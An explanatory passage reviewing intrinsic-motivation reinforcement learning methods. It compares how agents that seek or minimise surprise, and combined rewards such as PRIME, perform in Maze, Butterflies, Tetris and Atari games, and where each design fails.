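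The score has to come from the agent's own experience. Hugessen and colleagues use the relative difference between the entropy $H$ of the states visited in an episode and the entropy $H_{\text{rand}}$ that a random agent produces:

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|$$

They reason that a random agent doesn't respond to anything it senses, so an agent whose entropy is very different must be exerting some control. If the random agent's entropy is 20 bits, an agent that lowers its own to 8 scores 0.6 and one that raises its own to 22 scores 0.1, so the bandit would come to favour minimising.

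The main tests used Tetris and two other worlds, one built to favour seeking surprise and the other to favour minimising it. In Maze, nothing moves except the agent, which can look for an exit. In Butterflies, the agent can catch butterflies that move at random. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, in five separate runs.

| World | Always minimises | Always maximises | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
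| Maze | Stands still | Finds the exit | Maximises and finds the exit |
| Butterflies, 10 × 10 | Catches most of them | Catches none | Maximises and avoids them |
| Butterflies, 32 × 32 | Catches them | Catches none | Minimises and catches more than half |
| Tetris | Survives all 200 steps | Fails to solve the game | Minimises and survives all 200 steps |

The agent that chooses between seeking and minimising surprise therefore avoided the dark-room solution in Maze and behaved usefully in Tetris without being told which kind of environment it was in.

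The results were more mixed in MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The agent reliably found the direction with the larger change in entropy. In Freeway and Breakout, this brought it close to an agent trained on the score. But in Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, the agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as the random agent, so entropy did not reflect skill.

The result was different in the full Atari version of Freeway, where the agent that chose its direction scored slightly higher than the one that always maximised surprise, and both scored lower than an agent trained on the score. The minimiser scored zero, and Hugessen and colleagues report on their project page that it didn't move. Yet in Fickinger and colleagues' study, SMiRL, which has the same kind of reward, was the best of five methods at this game. The two studies used different learning algorithms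 and reset the density at different times, and such details evidently affect the results a great deal.

### When the larger change is the wrong one

The score has a flaw that shows up on the small Butterflies grid. Even a random agent catches most of the butterflies there, so its entropy is already low. Catching the rest changes the entropy about as much as avoiding them does, and the agent ended up avoiding them.

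An experiment on the large grid confirmed the pattern. With very few butterflies, the agent caught almost all of them. At intermediate densities, it kept switching direction. With many butterflies, it avoided them, even though they were easier to catch. The score measures how much the outcome differs from what random actions would produce, so where random actions already do some good, the agent may learn to undo that benefit.

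A small static room would cause the opposite mistake. As in SMiRL's stability test, a random agent's entropy would already be as high as possible. A maximiser would therefore score zero and an agent that stands still would score 1, so the bandit would learn to choose the do-nothing solution. Maze avoids this because its walls keep a random agent from seeing much of it, and a maximiser can therefore raise the entropy above the random agent's level.

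The score also depends on how well the agent has learned each direction. If finding a maze's exit takes longer to learn than standing still, minimising will score higher for a while, and the episodes spent minimising leave fewer for practising the alternative. The bonus for neglected directions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

More generally, the absolute value makes order and disorder count equally. A robot that wrecks a tidy room scores as highly as one that tidies a messy room, if both change the entropy by the same proportion. The agent can learn from this where it has influence, but it has no reason to prefer the outcome a person would want.

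### Rewards that can be added

Newer designs avoid switching by combining rewards that aren't exact opposites. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) added information gain to empowerment. Their grid world had lava that killed the agent and ice that made it slip at random.

An agent driven by information gain alone discovered the most squares, but it kept testing the ice and often slid into the lava. One driven by empowerment alone never left its starting state and never died. Its model initially assigned equal probability to every outcome of an untried action, so unexplored squares probably seemed to offer no control. The agent with both rewards explored most of the grid and avoided the ice after recognising it as uncontrollable. It discovered more squares per death than an agent with either reward alone.

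These agents knew their exact position. In a second experiment, the agent had to learn its own description of the world from images, and the advantage was smaller. In theory, pure noise should yield no information gain, but with the estimate that Mantiuk and colleagues used in this experiment, the agent kept watching walls that moved at random. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) deals with noise by monitoring learning progress instead.

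Furutanpey and Dustdar object to switching because it changes the reward while the agent is still learning. This objection is weaker against Hugessen and colleagues' agent, whose policy receives the current direction as an input. Their alternative, PRIME, aims to use one reward for both kinds of world:

$$U = H_{\text{total}} - (1+\lambda)\,H_{\text{noise}}$$

$H_{\text{total}}$ is the surprise that the agent expects from its next state, and $H_{\text{noise}}$ is the part that learning cannot remove. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and an unfamiliar action has 2 bits of total surprise, including 0.5 bits of noise. The action is worth 1.25 bits at first and −0.25 bits once the agent has learned everything it can. Watching 3 bits of familiar static is worth −1.5 bits. The agent therefore seeks surprise while it can learn from it, and avoids the noise that remains afterwards.

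The program can't calculate these quantities directly, so it estimates what remains to be learned mainly by counting how often the agent has tried each action in each situation. PRIME caught 3.47 butterflies per episode in the small version of Butterflies, and at its best it reached the exit in 79% of episodes in the small version of Maze. An agent rewarded for disagreement between its models did well in Maze but caught 1.72 butterflies, fewer than a random walker.

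But Random Network Distillation, an ordinary surprise seeker, also did well in both worlds. It caught almost as many butterflies as PRIME and, at its best, reached the exit every time, so these two worlds don't clearly require a combined reward. Hugessen and colleagues' maximiser caught no butterflies, perhaps because its density started afresh in every episode and moving butterflies provide variety within an episode. Random Network Distillation remembers earlier episodes, so a grid with few butterflies left is a rare sight for it, which gives it a reason to catch them. Furutanpey and Dustdar haven't yet compared PRIME with the agents that switch direction.

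PRIME's success in Maze didn't last. By the end of training, it reached the exit in only 4% of episodes, and the other agents without a task reward declined similarly. Furutanpey and Dustdar say their theory predicts this. As with learning progress, the reward runs out once the agent knows the maze. A static maze also has no noise to avoid, so the agent has no reason to prefer the exit to standing still.
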